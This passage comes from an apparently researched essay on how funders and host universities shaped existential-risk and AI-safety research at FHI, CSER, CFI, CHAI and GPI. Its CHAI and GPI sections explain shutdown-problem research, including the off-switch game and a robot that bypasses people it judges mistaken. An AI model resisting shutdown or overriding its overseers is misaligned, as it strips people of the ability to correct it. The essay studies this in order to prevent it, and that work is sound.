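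FHI's researchers studied how a shared model creates hidden links between companies that appear independent. They also looked at biases in the people who build and use the models. For instance, modellers who search for mistakes mainly when a result looks wrong will miss mistakes that produce plausible results. In 2015 the project produced a scoring system for systemic risk.

The subject was somewhat familiar to FHI, since Ord, Sandberg and Rafaela Hillerbrand had already written about errors in the analysis of very unlikely disasters. Suppose a safety study puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the study contains a serious error. The possible error matters far more than the estimate. In its question, Amlin applied similar reasoning to an industry.

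Even so, Sandberg judges that the work was "not a natural fit", and FHI later passed it to another Oxford institute. The work also took up the time of people with other specialisms. Sandberg's photograph of the team in January 2014 shows seven people. Stuart Armstrong, whom FHI had hired in 2011 to work on AI safety, co-wrote the project's 2014 report. Without Amlin's money, he would probably have spent that time on something closer to FHI's main concerns.

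The best-known result of the FutureTech programme was also not closely related to existential risk. In 2013 the economist Carl Frey and the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne estimated which jobs computers could take over. With help from other machine learning researchers, they labelled a sample of occupations as automatable or not, then trained a statistical model to predict those labels from the skills each occupation required. They applied the model to 702 occupations in the United States. The occupations with a high estimated probability of automation accounted for 47% of American employment.

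This 47% is the share of workers whose jobs computers might become technically able to do, perhaps within a decade or two. Many people read it as a forecast that those workers would lose their jobs, but it doesn't account for whether employers would find automation worthwhile or what new work might appear.

The Martin School had asked FutureTech to analyse long-range technological change and its possible social effects. That remit allowed a study of employment but did not require one, and Sandberg says the project developed in an unexpected direction. The research then continued outside FHI, in separate Martin School programmes on employment.

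Research on enhancement, insurance and automation each grew at FHI with a particular grant, then dwindled there or moved elsewhere within a few years of the grant's end. One would expect this pattern if funding shaped the agenda. The funders were the European Union, an insurance company and an interdisciplinary school at Oxford, none of which was mainly concerned with AI.

### The turn to artificial intelligence

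FHI's staff had discussed the dangers of AI since the institute's early days, but the subject was not a core part of their academic research until about 2010. In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risk. Its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014), which argues that a machine much more intelligent than people could be very hard to control and might pursue goals incompatible with human survival.

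The institute shifted towards AI while Bostrom was writing *Superintelligence*. In January 2011 it held its first conference explicitly about AI, where an early manuscript of the book circulated. Armstrong joined later that year and Daniel Dewey in 2012, both as technical researchers on AI safety. The institute held more conferences on AI in 2012 and 2013.

The first large grants for AI came afterwards. The Future of Life Institute announced its awards in July 2015, more than four years after the conference and about six years after Bostrom started the book. Open Philanthropy's first major grant came in 2017, so neither funder can have caused the turn. Sandberg says instead that the book's success led to the increase in funding. Musk's behaviour gives this some support, since he publicly praised *Superintelligence* before he financed the grants programme that supported FHI.

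The influence of smaller grants is harder to rule out. The Martin School agreed to fund FutureTech in 2011, and Timelines Wiki dates both the programme's launch and Armstrong's arrival to September of that year. The new money may have made the institute more willing to hire. It also helped the work on AI by bringing in the philosopher Vincent Müller, whom Sandberg credits with much of the success of the AI conferences. But the programme's remit covered future technology in general, and in late 2012 FHI was paying Armstrong from unassigned funds until it could find a grant to cover him, which suggests that no donor had asked for an AI safety researcher.

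FHI also set up the Alexander Tamas Initiative on Artificial Intelligence Safety, presumably named after its donor. Sandberg doesn't give its date or the size of the gift, but he places it before the AI policy centre that the Future of Life Institute funded. The private gifts he lists from before 2016 total less than £1 million, so this one was smaller than that if he counted it among them. The gift may have encouraged a change already under way.

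The prospect of donations was probably not why FHI turned to AI. In 2011 there was little money for AI safety anywhere, so a director who wanted to maximise income would have done better to stay with enhancement or look for more clients like Amlin. Individual donors are a possible exception. FHI reported about ten private gifts between 2008 and 2010, and some of those donors may have shared Bostrom's worries about AI.

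Progress in AI is another possible explanation for the turn, but it also fits the start poorly. Sandberg recalls that most mainstream thinkers in the early years did not see AI as advancing fast, and the rapid improvement in machine learning that surprised even specialists came in the 2010s. Progress better explains why FHI stayed with the subject.

The institute therefore most likely turned to AI because of Bostrom's own thinking, which the Martin School's fairly loose funding supported. Without Martin's money, the institute might not have existed. The money gave Bostrom and his colleagues time, and they chose to work on AI.

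### What grew after the large grants

The later money's effects are easier to see in the institute's size and composition. FHI began with a director and three salaried researchers and grew to about 40 staff at its peak, shortly before the pandemic.

Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant left FHI's choice of topics largely open. FHI planned to put £1 million of it into unrestricted reserves, raising them from about £327,000 to £1.327 million, and to spend the rest on new junior staff. Academic grants arrived irregularly, but with more than a year's income in reserve, FHI could hire someone without waiting for the result of a grant application, or keep a researcher on between grants.

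The foundation also published its reservations. It thought that FHI's junior researchers lacked supervision and that the institute had limited technical knowledge of machine learning and biotechnology, though it was pleased that some recent recruits had backgrounds in machine learning. None of this was a condition of the grant, but FHI's staff reviewed the page before publication and so knew what their funder hoped to see. If FHI later hired more technical researchers, it may have been responding to the foundation, to the weaknesses themselves, or to both.

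#### Biosecurity

Open Philanthropy was more specific about what it wanted in biosecurity, the effort to prevent or contain dangerous outbreaks. In 2016 it gave FHI £88,922 to hire Piers Millett, and later explained that he would meet "what we view as a key staffing need". Sandberg's record suggests that a distinct programme followed. FHI's researchers attended the United Nations meeting on biological weapons in December 2017, and biosecurity was one of the main purposes of the 2018 award. During the Covid-19 pandemic the team worked on forecasts and on how well government restrictions reduced infections.

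FHI had been interested in biological risks before this. Its 2008 conference and book covered global catastrophic risks in general, and its staff took part in a biosecurity workshop at the German foreign ministry in 2014. But the interest came from philosophers rather than a team of specialists. Biosecurity is the clearest case of a private funder helping to decide which kind of expert FHI hired.

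#### AI governance

Grants have supported AI governance for longer. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 call for proposals required any new centre to work on AI policy, so Bostrom's winning application committed FHI to the subject two years before FHI launched its Governance of AI Program. The political scientist Allan Dafoe joined in 2017 to set up the programme, and Open Philanthropy's general grant that year paid for part of it. The programme grew into FHI's largest team and became independent of Oxford in 2021.

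Sandberg gives an intellectual explanation: even if researchers found a way to make AI safe, someone would still have to ensure that companies and governments used it. FHI's staff already had some interest in policy before the 2015 grant. They wrote a policy brief on unprecedented technological risks in 2014, and they modelled a race between teams developing AI, in which the prospect of a winner taking everything can push competitors to neglect safety. A few researchers could do such work alongside other projects, but a programme with its own director and research agenda needed steady money. The grants probably turned an existing interest into the institute's largest activity.

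#### Training, and money that FHI did not spend

Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* lists three areas that would receive the largest shares of the 2018 award: a training programme under the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, biosecurity research and the Governance of AI Program. Sandberg calls the foundation's funding "unrestricted", which fairly describes most of the 2017 grant. The 2018 award looks more like several programme grants combined, though FHI may have proposed the programmes itself.

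The Research Scholars Programme began in 2018 and gave young researchers two years at FHI to explore and contribute to its work. A scholarship scheme for doctoral students started in the same year and attracted people from law, engineering, computer science, clinical medicine and zoology. Sandberg says the staff wanted such schemes because most job applicants were too absorbed in narrow subjects. The foundation's reason was to bring more people into the field. It gave another $5.6 million for doctoral students and early-career researchers in 2020 and 2021, more than a quarter of its total funding for FHI.

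The headline figure of £13.3 million overstates what FHI received. According to the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018), £6 million was a firm commitment and further funds were earmarked for recruitment. By January 2021 Open Philanthropy had committed $12.25 million, roughly 70% of the maximum, with the rest dependent on successful hiring. Sandberg adds that a large part of the grant remained unspent because the Faculty of Philosophy had little administrative capacity to recruit staff and later froze hiring. The foundation therefore offered to fund more growth than the faculty would permit, and the grant total does not show how far FHI would have expanded if the faculty had agreed.

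Short contracts made it easy to use funding to change FHI's research topics. FHI usually employed researchers for two or three years, and Sandberg estimates that about 30% of them received an offer to stay longer. With that much turnover, a director can move an institute to a new subject through the next round of hiring, without persuading current researchers to switch.

The money may also have influenced how long FHI stayed with AI. Sandberg describes its usual method as taking up a neglected topic, showing that progress was possible, and moving on once others had established a field. FHI largely left enhancement after about five years, but AI was still central when the institute closed, thirteen years after the first conference. FHI stayed partly because AI was becoming more important, and the governance team's departure does fit the usual method. But large awards for AI from 2015 onward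 also gave FHI a reason to stay. These awards came too late to have started the turn to AI, but they may have delayed a turn to something else.

### A public funder for the same questions

The European Research Council is a useful comparison because it funds research in all fields and has no particular commitment to AI or effective altruism. Its €2 million went to UnPrEDICT, a project led by Bostrom. The aim was to improve on the precautionary principle, the idea that society should hold back from a possibly dangerous technology until scientists have resolved the uncertainty. The applicants pointed out that the research needed to resolve that uncertainty can itself be dangerous, as when a laboratory makes a virus more infectious to study it.

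According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, Bostrom's team proposed three case studies: geoengineering, biotechnology with both peaceful and harmful uses, and machine intelligence. The proposal answered the council's 2014 call, so it gives some idea of FHI's interests just before the large AI grants, with AI prominent but not the only subject. Applicants choose examples partly to suit reviewers, however, so the breadth may have been tactical. CORDIS gives the project's title as "Environmental Decisions Involving Catastrophic Threats", while the Oxford Martin School's *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015) has "Ethical Decisions". The difference may only be a slip, but "Environmental" places the project in a more established field.

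The project moved closer to FHI's other interests as it went on. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4*, which covers the year to March 2021, replaces geoengineering as a case study with information hazards, meaning true information that could do harm if it spread. The grant supported Bostrom's paper on the "vulnerable world hypothesis", which holds that there may be a level of technology at which civilisation would almost certainly be devastated unless the world becomes much better at coordinating. It also supported a report by the engineer Eric Drexler on how advanced AI might develop as a range of services instead of a single agent with its own goals. Another strand concerned "windfall clauses", under which AI companies would promise to share extremely large profits.

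Some of these outputs would have fitted easily into an Open Philanthropy grant. FHI could therefore pursue similar questions with public money won in a general academic competition, though it had to present them as a contribution to decision theory and the ethics of risk. This weakens the claim that only donors already worried about AI would have paid for such work. It is weaker evidence that other funders would have paid for it on a larger scale, since one award of €2 million over several years could support a small group but not an institute of 40 people.

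The form of the funding may have affected what FHI published as well as what it studied. Its early staff felt obliged to write conventional papers, and by July 2007 the institute had published 40 journal articles and 40 other articles and chapters. Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, reports that the pressure to publish such papers fell over time, and that FHI's differences with the faculty widened as it attracted money with fewer obligations. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told him that the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. The magazine that ran the article receives money from Open Philanthropy, but Bowerman's remark does not flatter the foundation in particular, and Sandberg's account also shows that FHI and the faculty had different standards.

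### How FHI described its purpose

FHI's mission statements, which Sandberg collects in an appendix, show how its public description of itself changed. None of them mentions AI as he quotes them, so they don't show the largest change in FHI's agenda.

In 2005 the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) promised to study how technology might "change human beings and transform the human condition", wording that suits an institute interested in enhancement. By 2008 FHI had dropped the reference to changing human beings and spoke only of bringing excellent scholarship to big questions. The emphasis then moved from understanding the future towards improving it. In 2011 FHI promised on its website to clarify the choices that would shape the long-term future, and at a strategy meeting that year the staff described the institute as primarily about improving that future. From 2017 FHI said that it explored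 what people could do now to ensure a long and flourishing future.

FHI had therefore begun to move towards practical action before it received the large grants. It had reasons besides those grants, including the Martin School's insistence that its institutes explain how their research could change the world.

A 2016 revision looks more like the result of effective altruism's influence. FHI now said it chose questions that were critically important, unduly neglected and open to some progress, which are the standard tests effective altruists use to compare causes. The new wording was online by October 2016, a month after Open Philanthropy's first small grant and five months before its first large one. That timing is consistent with FHI adjusting its language for a prospective funder.

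A simpler explanation, though, is that the researchers and the foundation were drawing on a common set of ideas, some of which had come from FHI. Ord had helped to found effective altruism while working at FHI, and Sandberg says that the movement influenced how the institute chose its topics. In April 2006 Bostrom wrote that FHI concentrated on questions that were "amenable to analysis" and where new insights would bring the greatest benefit. All of the formula's three tests except neglectedness were therefore in place a decade before the foundation gave FHI anything.

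### Topics with no grant behind them

According to Sandberg's account, several of FHI's interests had no large grant. Its researchers wrote for years about why humanity has seen no sign of alien civilisations, and Sandberg worked on the physical limits of what a future civilisation could achieve. This work continued under every funder, which suggests that staff always had some freedom to follow their curiosity.

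Research on digital minds is the clearest late example. This research is about whether AI systems, or brains copied into software, could have interests that matter morally, and how people might share a society with them. Bostrom had published a paper in 2006 on whether running the same computation twice produces more experience than running it once, but the subject became a larger part of FHI's work only in the institute's final years, when the philosopher Robert Long led a programme on it. The European project supported some of the research. None of Open Philanthropy's eight grants has digital minds in its title, and the main papers date from 2021 to 2023, after the faculty had stopped FHI from raising new money, so the prospect of a grant to FHI was not what drew the researchers to the subject.

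## Cambridge, Berkeley and the Global Priorities Institute: different funders and hosts compared

FHI kept one director for nineteen years while its funders changed. The other university centres can be compared with each other, because they worked on overlapping questions in the same years with different funders, hosts and founders. CSER and CFI share a university and a founder, Huw Price, but began with different funders. CHAI and GPI had the same main funder, Open Philanthropy, but CHAI is part of a computer science department and GPI was part of a philosophy faculty.

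| Centre | Main early funders | Host | Founders' fields | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSER | Jaan Tallinn and other donors | Cambridge, in a centre for the arts, social sciences and humanities | Astronomy, philosophy, software | Catastrophic risks of all kinds |
| CFI | Leverhulme Trust | Cambridge, with three partner universities | Philosophy | AI, in the near and long term |
| CHAI | Open Philanthropy | Berkeley, in computer science | Computer science | Making AI serve human preferences |
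| GPI | Open Philanthropy and two private donors | Oxford, in philosophy | Philosophy | How to do the most good |

Donors picked founders partly for the departments they worked in, so a difference between two centres often has more than one possible cause. Comparing the centres is more useful for ruling out causes than for establishing them. For example, if two centres with the same funder do quite different research, the funder's preferences cannot fully explain the difference.

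### CSER: mixed donors and a wide scope

CRASSH, an arts and humanities centre at Cambridge, hosted the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). CRASSH's page *About CSER* lists four areas of research: biological risks, environmental risks, risks from AI, and the management of extreme technological risk in general. CSER's three goals are to understand existential risk, find ways to reduce it, and build the field.

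*An Anthology of Global Risk* (Beard and Hobson, 2024) gives an idea of how widely CSER's interests range. Many of its 23 chapters are by CSER researchers. Three are mainly about AI, covering methods for exploring its possible futures, early warning signs of major advances, and responsibility for autonomous weapons. Another three concern climate change or attempts to engineer the climate. Others cover bioengineering, nuclear disarmament and the lifespans of states. In another chapter, Lara Mani and two colleagues compare the locations of active volcanoes with those of important factories and transport routes, and argue that a fairly small eruption in the wrong place could do damage worldwide.

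The anthology may exaggerate CSER's breadth. Its editors, Beard and Hobson, think the wider field concentrates, "arguably disproportionately", on technologies such as AI and biotechnology that many of its members also want to see developed. They trace this to the field's origins among transhumanists, who hope to use technology to transform human abilities, and to the later arrival of money and researchers from effective altruism. This opinion gave them a reason to favour chapters on other subjects, though they could only choose from existing work.

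CSER's breadth does not seem to reflect the wishes of Tallinn, its best-known donor. Business Insider's *Cambridge has opened a new £10 million research facility* described the centre in 2016 simply as funded by him, and his other giving in this period included the Puerto Rico conference on AI. If his worries had set CSER's agenda, AI would presumably have taken a larger share of it. Other donors may have helped keep the agenda broad. The Templeton World Charity Foundation, which has a general interest in "big questions", supported a CSER project on managing extreme technological risk.

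The founders and the university account for more of CSER's agenda. Martin Rees had written about a wide range of threats in *Our Final Century* (2003), nine years before CSER was founded. Cambridge then supplied senior academics who already had established subjects. The economist Partha Dasgupta chaired CSER's management board and, according to the University of Cambridge, organised a major workshop on the ethics of climate change with two Vatican academies. William Sutherland, a conservation scientist, co-wrote four of the anthology's chapters. Two of these concern horizon scanning, in which specialists propose emerging issues, then vote on and debate them to produce a shortlist. Sutherland already used the method in conservation, and CSER applied it to bioengineering.

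It is harder to say whether the donors chose CSER for its breadth or merely tolerated it. Their variety would have made it difficult for any one of them to narrow the centre's scope, but a varied group of founders was also more likely to attract varied donors.

### CFI: from value alignment to culture and present-day harms

CFI limited itself to AI but approached it from more disciplines. At its opening, Business Insider listed six projects:

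- **Science, value and the future of intelligence**, on the value judgements built into scientific ideas of intelligence.
- **Policy and responsible innovation**, on how researchers, companies and policymakers could develop AI responsibly.
- **The value alignment problem**, on preventing AI systems from inadvertently acting against human values.
- **Kinds of intelligence**, on how human, animal and machine minds differ.
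- **Autonomous weapons**, on the prospects for regulating them.
- **Agents and persons**, on whether AI systems could be agents or persons, and what that would mean for people's idea of themselves.

A computer science department would have been unlikely to produce this list of projects. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Completed Projects* describes the agents and persons project as looking for lessons in corporations and nations, familiar examples of non-human agents. In an early account of the centre, Price remarked that philosophy of science was "very well represented". The centre's project leaders included the philosophers of science Anna Alexandrova and Stephen John, and the political theorist David Runciman. Stuart Russell led the Berkeley branch, which also gave the centre a link to technical work on alignment.

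Many of the first projects had ended by 2020, and research on culture and justice became much more prominent. This research began with AI Narratives, a 2017 joint project with the Royal Society on how fiction and public discussion influence what people expect of AI. A successor, Global AI Narratives, aimed to collect stories about AI from parts of the world that English-language debate tends to leave out. The Templeton World Charity Foundation published the project's rationale, that the United States and Europe dominated discussion of a technology that would affect everyone. *Kanta Dihal*, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's profile of one of the researchers involved, also lists a project called Decolonising AI.

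Sarah Dillon, a lecturer in literature and film in Cambridge's Faculty of English, directed the programme on narratives and justice. According to CogX's *Dr Sarah Dillon*, it examined the cultural settings in which people imagine and build AI, and the consequences for diversity and social justice. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence describes one strand that draws on feminist, queer and postcolonial theory, and another that examines what drones reveal about the societies that use them.

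Stiftung Mercator, a German foundation, later gave €3.8 million to the universities of Bonn and Cambridge for "Desirable Digitalisation", a project on harms that AI was already causing. The philosophers Markus Gabriel and Stephen Cave were to lead it (University of Bonn, 2022). The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence introduces the project with the examples of racial bias in healthcare algorithms and misinformation that weakens faith in democracy.

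New funders paid for some of this later work, but they probably did not start CFI's shift away from the long term. AI Narratives began in 2017, five years before the Mercator grant, and Price's early list of ten projects already included narratives, democracy, and the fairness of machine learning. The later donors enlarged interests that the centre had developed while the Leverhulme Trust provided most of its funding. They may still have affected the balance between themes, because a theme with €3.8 million in funding can employ far more people than one without it.

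Philosophy of science was probably important at CFI because of Price and the colleagues he recruited. The later role of literary scholars depended on Cambridge having a large English faculty whose members wanted to work on AI. Because the trust had set no topics, the centre could close projects and start others without having to persuade a donor. CFI's initial breadth had no single identifiable cause, since the trust wanted it, Price favoured it, and Cambridge had people who could do the work.

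### CHAI: a worry turned into a mathematical model

Russell argues that AI is dangerous because engineers give machines a fixed objective and then make them very good at achieving it. If the objective omits something people care about, a more capable machine will do more damage. In *Progress Report*, Russell (2020) calls this approach the "standard model" of AI and proposes replacing it with a machine whose only aim is to help people get the future they prefer. The machine is uncertain what they prefer and treats their behaviour as evidence.

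CHAI turned this philosophical position into a research programme through a mathematical model called the assistance game. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) set out the model under the name in its title. The game has two players, a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on what happens in the world and on θ (theta), a number or set of numbers that describes the human's preferences. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and revises those probabilities as it watches the human act. Because the two share a reward, the robot has a reason to learn θ and the human has a reason to teach it.

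The paper illustrates this with a robot that helps someone make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ. The robot initially treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose θ, the value of a paperclip, is 0.49 and a staple is worth 0.51. A person who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. A robot that expects people to behave like this would infer from two staples that θ is below 0.5, with an average estimate of 0.25. At that estimate, 90 staples look better (67.5) than 50 of each (50), so the robot would make 90 staples, which are really worth 45.9 to the person. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot infers that the two items are about equally valuable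 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 on the first move and gains 4.1 on the second.

Much earlier work on inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the people a machine observes are doing the task as well as they can. The example contradicts this assumption by proving that the best way to teach a task can differ from the best way to do it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then tested the idea in simulated navigation with 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, and the robot learned more from demonstrations designed to teach than from expert ones.

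They also proved that the game can be solved as a planning problem with a single decision-maker who cannot see part of the situation. Computer scientists already had algorithms for such problems, so other researchers could try to solve larger versions of the game and compare their results. Work of this kind is much easier to publish at a machine learning conference than an argument about humanity's future.

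*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), one of the follow-up papers, addresses the worry that a machine might resist being turned off because it cannot achieve its objective if it is off. Its robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while a human decides whether to stop it. Call the plan's value to the human U. Acting at once is worth the average of U over everything the robot considers possible, and switching off is worth zero. If the human is rational, they will block only harmful plans, so waiting is worth the average after every negative value of U is replaced with zero. Waiting is therefore never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could turn out to be either helpful or harmful.

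The result weakens when people make mistakes. The paper's example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. A robot that is confident of what people want, but doubts their judgement, will calculate that it does better by bypassing them. Russell concedes that the game only partly solves the problem, because a machine that wrongly believed it knew human preferences perfectly could still resist shutdown. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), by other researchers, reworks the model so that the human first communicates preferences to the robot. It finds that when the human is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it remains uncertain.

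Another line of papers concerned computation. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) used the fact that the human knows everything relevant to reduce the computation needed to solve assistance games exactly by an exponential factor. It also removed the assumption that the human is perfectly rational. Even so, assistance games stayed small for years, typically with about ten possible goals or fewer.

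Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, tried a much larger assistance game, in which an assistant helps someone build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft without knowing which of about 10<sup>400</sup> possible plans the person is following. In simulation, a model of a human player working alone took 200 building actions and completed 71% of the house on average. With the assistant, it took 158 and completed 80%. Real players also needed fewer actions with the assistant, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant.

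The assistance game leaves out part of the worry it was meant to formalise. The 2016 paper on the game attributes misalignment entirely to missing information, and assumes that engineers could program in the right reward if they could specify it. But today's systems acquire their behaviour through training, and many people who worry about advanced AI fear that training could produce a machine with a different goal, however well its makers describe the one they want. The game assumes that the robot already has the goal of helping. This is a reasonable way to isolate one problem, but solving the game would not be enough to dispel Bostrom's fears about superintelligence.

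#### Russell, his department and his funder

The core of this research came from Russell, who had proposed inverse reinforcement learning in 1998. The paper on the assistance game appeared in June 2016, two months before Open Philanthropy recommended its founding grant to CHAI. The paper's acknowledgements include the Future of Life Institute and CHAI itself, along with DARPA and a Berkeley centre for research on self-driving cars. Laidlaw and colleagues also credit Alan Fern and others with introducing a version of the model in 2014, as a problem about computer assistants. Machine learning researchers might therefore have developed a similar model without a donor worried about human extinction.

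The department influenced the form of CHAI's work. At the start, Open Philanthropy named six computer scientists and one psychologist, Tom Griffiths, as co-investigators and collaborators. Russell reported that CHAI aimed most of its papers at the most selective mainstream conferences because he did not want the new model to stay inside a "relatively small and cloistered AI safety community". CHAI also had a practical reason to do this, since it had roughly 25 doctoral students by 2020 and computer science students need conference papers to get jobs.

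The centre framed its work differently for different audiences. The conference paper on the assistance game mentions the long-term future of AI in a single clause, next to self-driving cars and personal assistants, while the centre's 2020 report has a section on its contributions to public awareness of existential risk from AI.

Some of the founding grant's suggested topics, such as the trade-offs a machine should make between different people, suited computer science less well. By 2020 CHAI had generalised a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi to groups whose members have different beliefs, and Russell had taught a course on the subject with professors of economics and philosophy. But most of the published papers still dealt with one person and one machine. The host's standards may have favoured the simpler case, or it may have been the sensible place to start.

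CHAI later broadened its research to include subjects common at large AI laboratories. Russell (2023), in *Progress Report*, counts 32 papers by student researchers in a year and lists recommender systems and the robustness of neural networks among the subjects. In one project, CHAI researchers beat superhuman Go programs with a strategy that, according to the report, no human would fall for. The centre held its first government-funded workshop in October 2022, with money from the US National Science Foundation. In 2026 it invited about 250 people to its tenth annual meeting, according to *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (CHAI, 2026).

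There is no sign that Open Philanthropy asked for conference papers, but it wanted safety research to gain a place within machine learning, and Russell's department rewarded that. When a funder picks a host whose ordinary incentives already serve its purpose, the funder's influence and the host's produce the same evidence.

### GPI: effective altruism's questions in academic journals

GPI's founders chose a university for strategic reasons. Wiblin, Hutchinson and Harris (2017), introducing a podcast interview about the new institute, compared its task to the rise of neoliberalism, which they said was a fringe movement in economics in the 1940s and 1950s but later changed government policy across the English-speaking world. They attributed this success partly to heavy investment in training academics. Michelle Hutchinson, who was setting up GPI, hoped that philosophers and economists at Oxford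 could win similar attention for the question of how to improve the world most. Open Philanthropy provided seed money, and two private philanthropists promised about the same amount.

*Introducing GPI's new research agenda* described the Global Priorities Institute's question as what to do with limited resources "if our aim is to do the most good". Almost any subject could fit that question, but Greaves (2019) organised the agenda more narrowly, around longtermism, in *A research agenda for the Global Priorities Institute*.

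The publications follow this agenda closely. The Global Priorities Institute's closing list, which includes outsiders' working papers as well as work by staff and affiliates, has about 100 philosophy papers. Forty are on the ethics of future generations, including the value of creating additional happy people and whether it makes sense to compare infinitely large populations. Another 27 are on decision theory. Several discuss "fanaticism", the view that a tiny chance of an enormous benefit can be worth more than a modest benefit that is guaranteed. Some papers argue against longtermist conclusions.

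The economics papers range more widely, from discount rates and falling populations to how far the results of one policy trial apply elsewhere. Staff and affiliates published in leading philosophy and economics journals, including *Ethics*, *Noûs*, the *American Economic Review* and *Econometrica*. Only affiliates, not staff, published in the last two, so the institute seems to have gained some of its standing in economics through its association with them.

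The Global Priorities Institute came to AI late. Its list of philosophy papers has thirteen on the risks of AI and nine on digital minds, and none of the dated ones is from before 2023, though work on some will have begun earlier because philosophy journals are slow. They include studies of whether machines would seize power, whether it would be wrong to create AI systems that willingly serve people, and whether consciousness requires a biological body. Economists wrote about how advanced AI might affect growth, and how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting for that growth. By late 2024 the institute had separate agendas for philosophy, economics and psychology, and the philosophy agenda included both digital minds and advanced AI.

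The timing fits two explanations equally well. In 2022, Open Philanthropy moved its support for GPI into its work on global catastrophic risks, and ChatGPT came out that November. A philosopher who began a paper on AI in 2023 could have been responding to either event, or to colleagues at FHI, which was part of the same faculty.

Individual appointments also had a large effect. The psychologist Lucius Caviola wrote or co-wrote all nineteen psychology publications on the list, eight of them on AI or digital minds, including a survey of what AI researchers and the public believe about subjective experience in machines. Three philosophers, Adam Bales, Elliott Thornley and David Thorstad, wrote or co-wrote ten of the thirteen papers on AI risk. The stated plans for Open Philanthropy's first two grants mentioned fellows only in philosophy and economics, so the funder doesn't appear to have planned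 the move into psychology. Directors also influenced the research. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Vivalt credits her predecessor, Hilary Greaves, with building a community in philosophy and economics. Vivalt's field was the use of evidence in policy, and three of the nine papers under that heading are hers.

GPI's choice of journals reflects the standards of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, but its founders went to Oxford precisely because they wanted to meet those standards. Its emphasis on longtermism is equally hard to attribute to either Greaves or Open Philanthropy. Greaves was developing the philosophical case for longtermism, Open Philanthropy was interested in it, and both belonged to the intellectual world of effective altruism, so there was probably no particular point at which one persuaded the other.

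### One problem in two disciplines

CHAI and GPI both worked on how to build a machine that does not resist shutdown, so comparing them can show how the host affects work on the same question. The problem originated outside both centres. "The Off-Switch Game" builds on a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and others, most of them from MIRI, a Californian nonprofit.

In response to the shutdown problem, computer scientists at Berkeley argued that a robot has a reason to let people stop it if it is unsure what they want. At Oxford, Thornley described the problem as a puzzle for decision theorists and published in *Philosophical Studies*. He proposed an agent that has preferences between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time, but none between a longer run and a shorter one. It would then see no point in making sacrifices to delay its own shutdown. The idea draws on a long philosophical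 debate about whether a rational agent can lack a preference between two options without regarding them as equally good.

Open Philanthropy funded both centres, so the difference in method reflects the scholars' training and their hosts. Their shared interest in shutdown may owe more to the funders. Donors worried about advanced AI supported the small community in which the problem first circulated, then paid for university posts whose holders read that community's work. The disciplinary line had also blurred by 2025, when Thornley and four co-authors presented a paper on training agents that don't resist shutdown at a technical AI safety conference.

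### Harvard and MIT: other donors, other questions

The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, which began in the months after CFI and CHAI opened, shows what donors with different concerns funded. Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard’s Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017) announced a fund of $27 million, meant to bring social scientists, humanities scholars and people from other fields into work on AI. GeekWire reported that LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and the Omidyar Network, set up by eBay's founder, gave $10 million each. The Knight Foundation, best known for supporting journalism, gave $5 million, and the investor James Pallotta and the Hewlett Foundation gave $1 million each. Harvard Law School described the initiative's emphasis as applied research and education.

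MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M to projects* lists the first round of grants. The two main institutions, the Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, received $5.9 million for work on media and information quality, social and criminal justice, and autonomous vehicles. Another $1.7 million went to seven other organisations. Among these, AI Now in New York would study bias and data collection, and Data & Society would study the human labour hidden in supposedly automatic systems. The announcement does not mention human extinction or machines more intelligent than people.

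About three-quarters of the Harvard and MIT money came from technology fortunes, and it paid for studies of criminal justice and misinformation. This weakens the explanation that Berkeley and Oxford studied existential risk because technology fortunes naturally lead to such research. The comparison also weakens the explanation that progress in AI dictated their questions, since all these centres faced the same technology in 2017 but drew different conclusions about what was urgent.

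Part of the difference probably came from the hosts rather than the donors, though. The Berkman Klein Center had studied the internet's effects on law and society for about two decades, and would probably have approached AI in a similar way with almost any funder. As with Russell, the funders had picked people already interested in what they wanted to fund.

CFI comes closer to a fair test, because it was among the seven smaller recipients. The MIT Media Lab records that CFI would bring together lawyers and technical researchers to work on interpretability, the attempt to make a system's decisions understandable to people, ahead of new European data protection rules. So CFI studied value alignment with the Leverhulme Trust's money, interpretability with money from the Harvard and MIT donors, and racial bias with Mercator's. The University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence governance,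 ethics and foresight* describes CFI's remit as covering both short-term and long-term questions, which made all three grants easy to accept. Donors could considerably affect such a centre's output just by choosing which of its existing interests to fund.

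## What publication data show about topics, disciplines and authors

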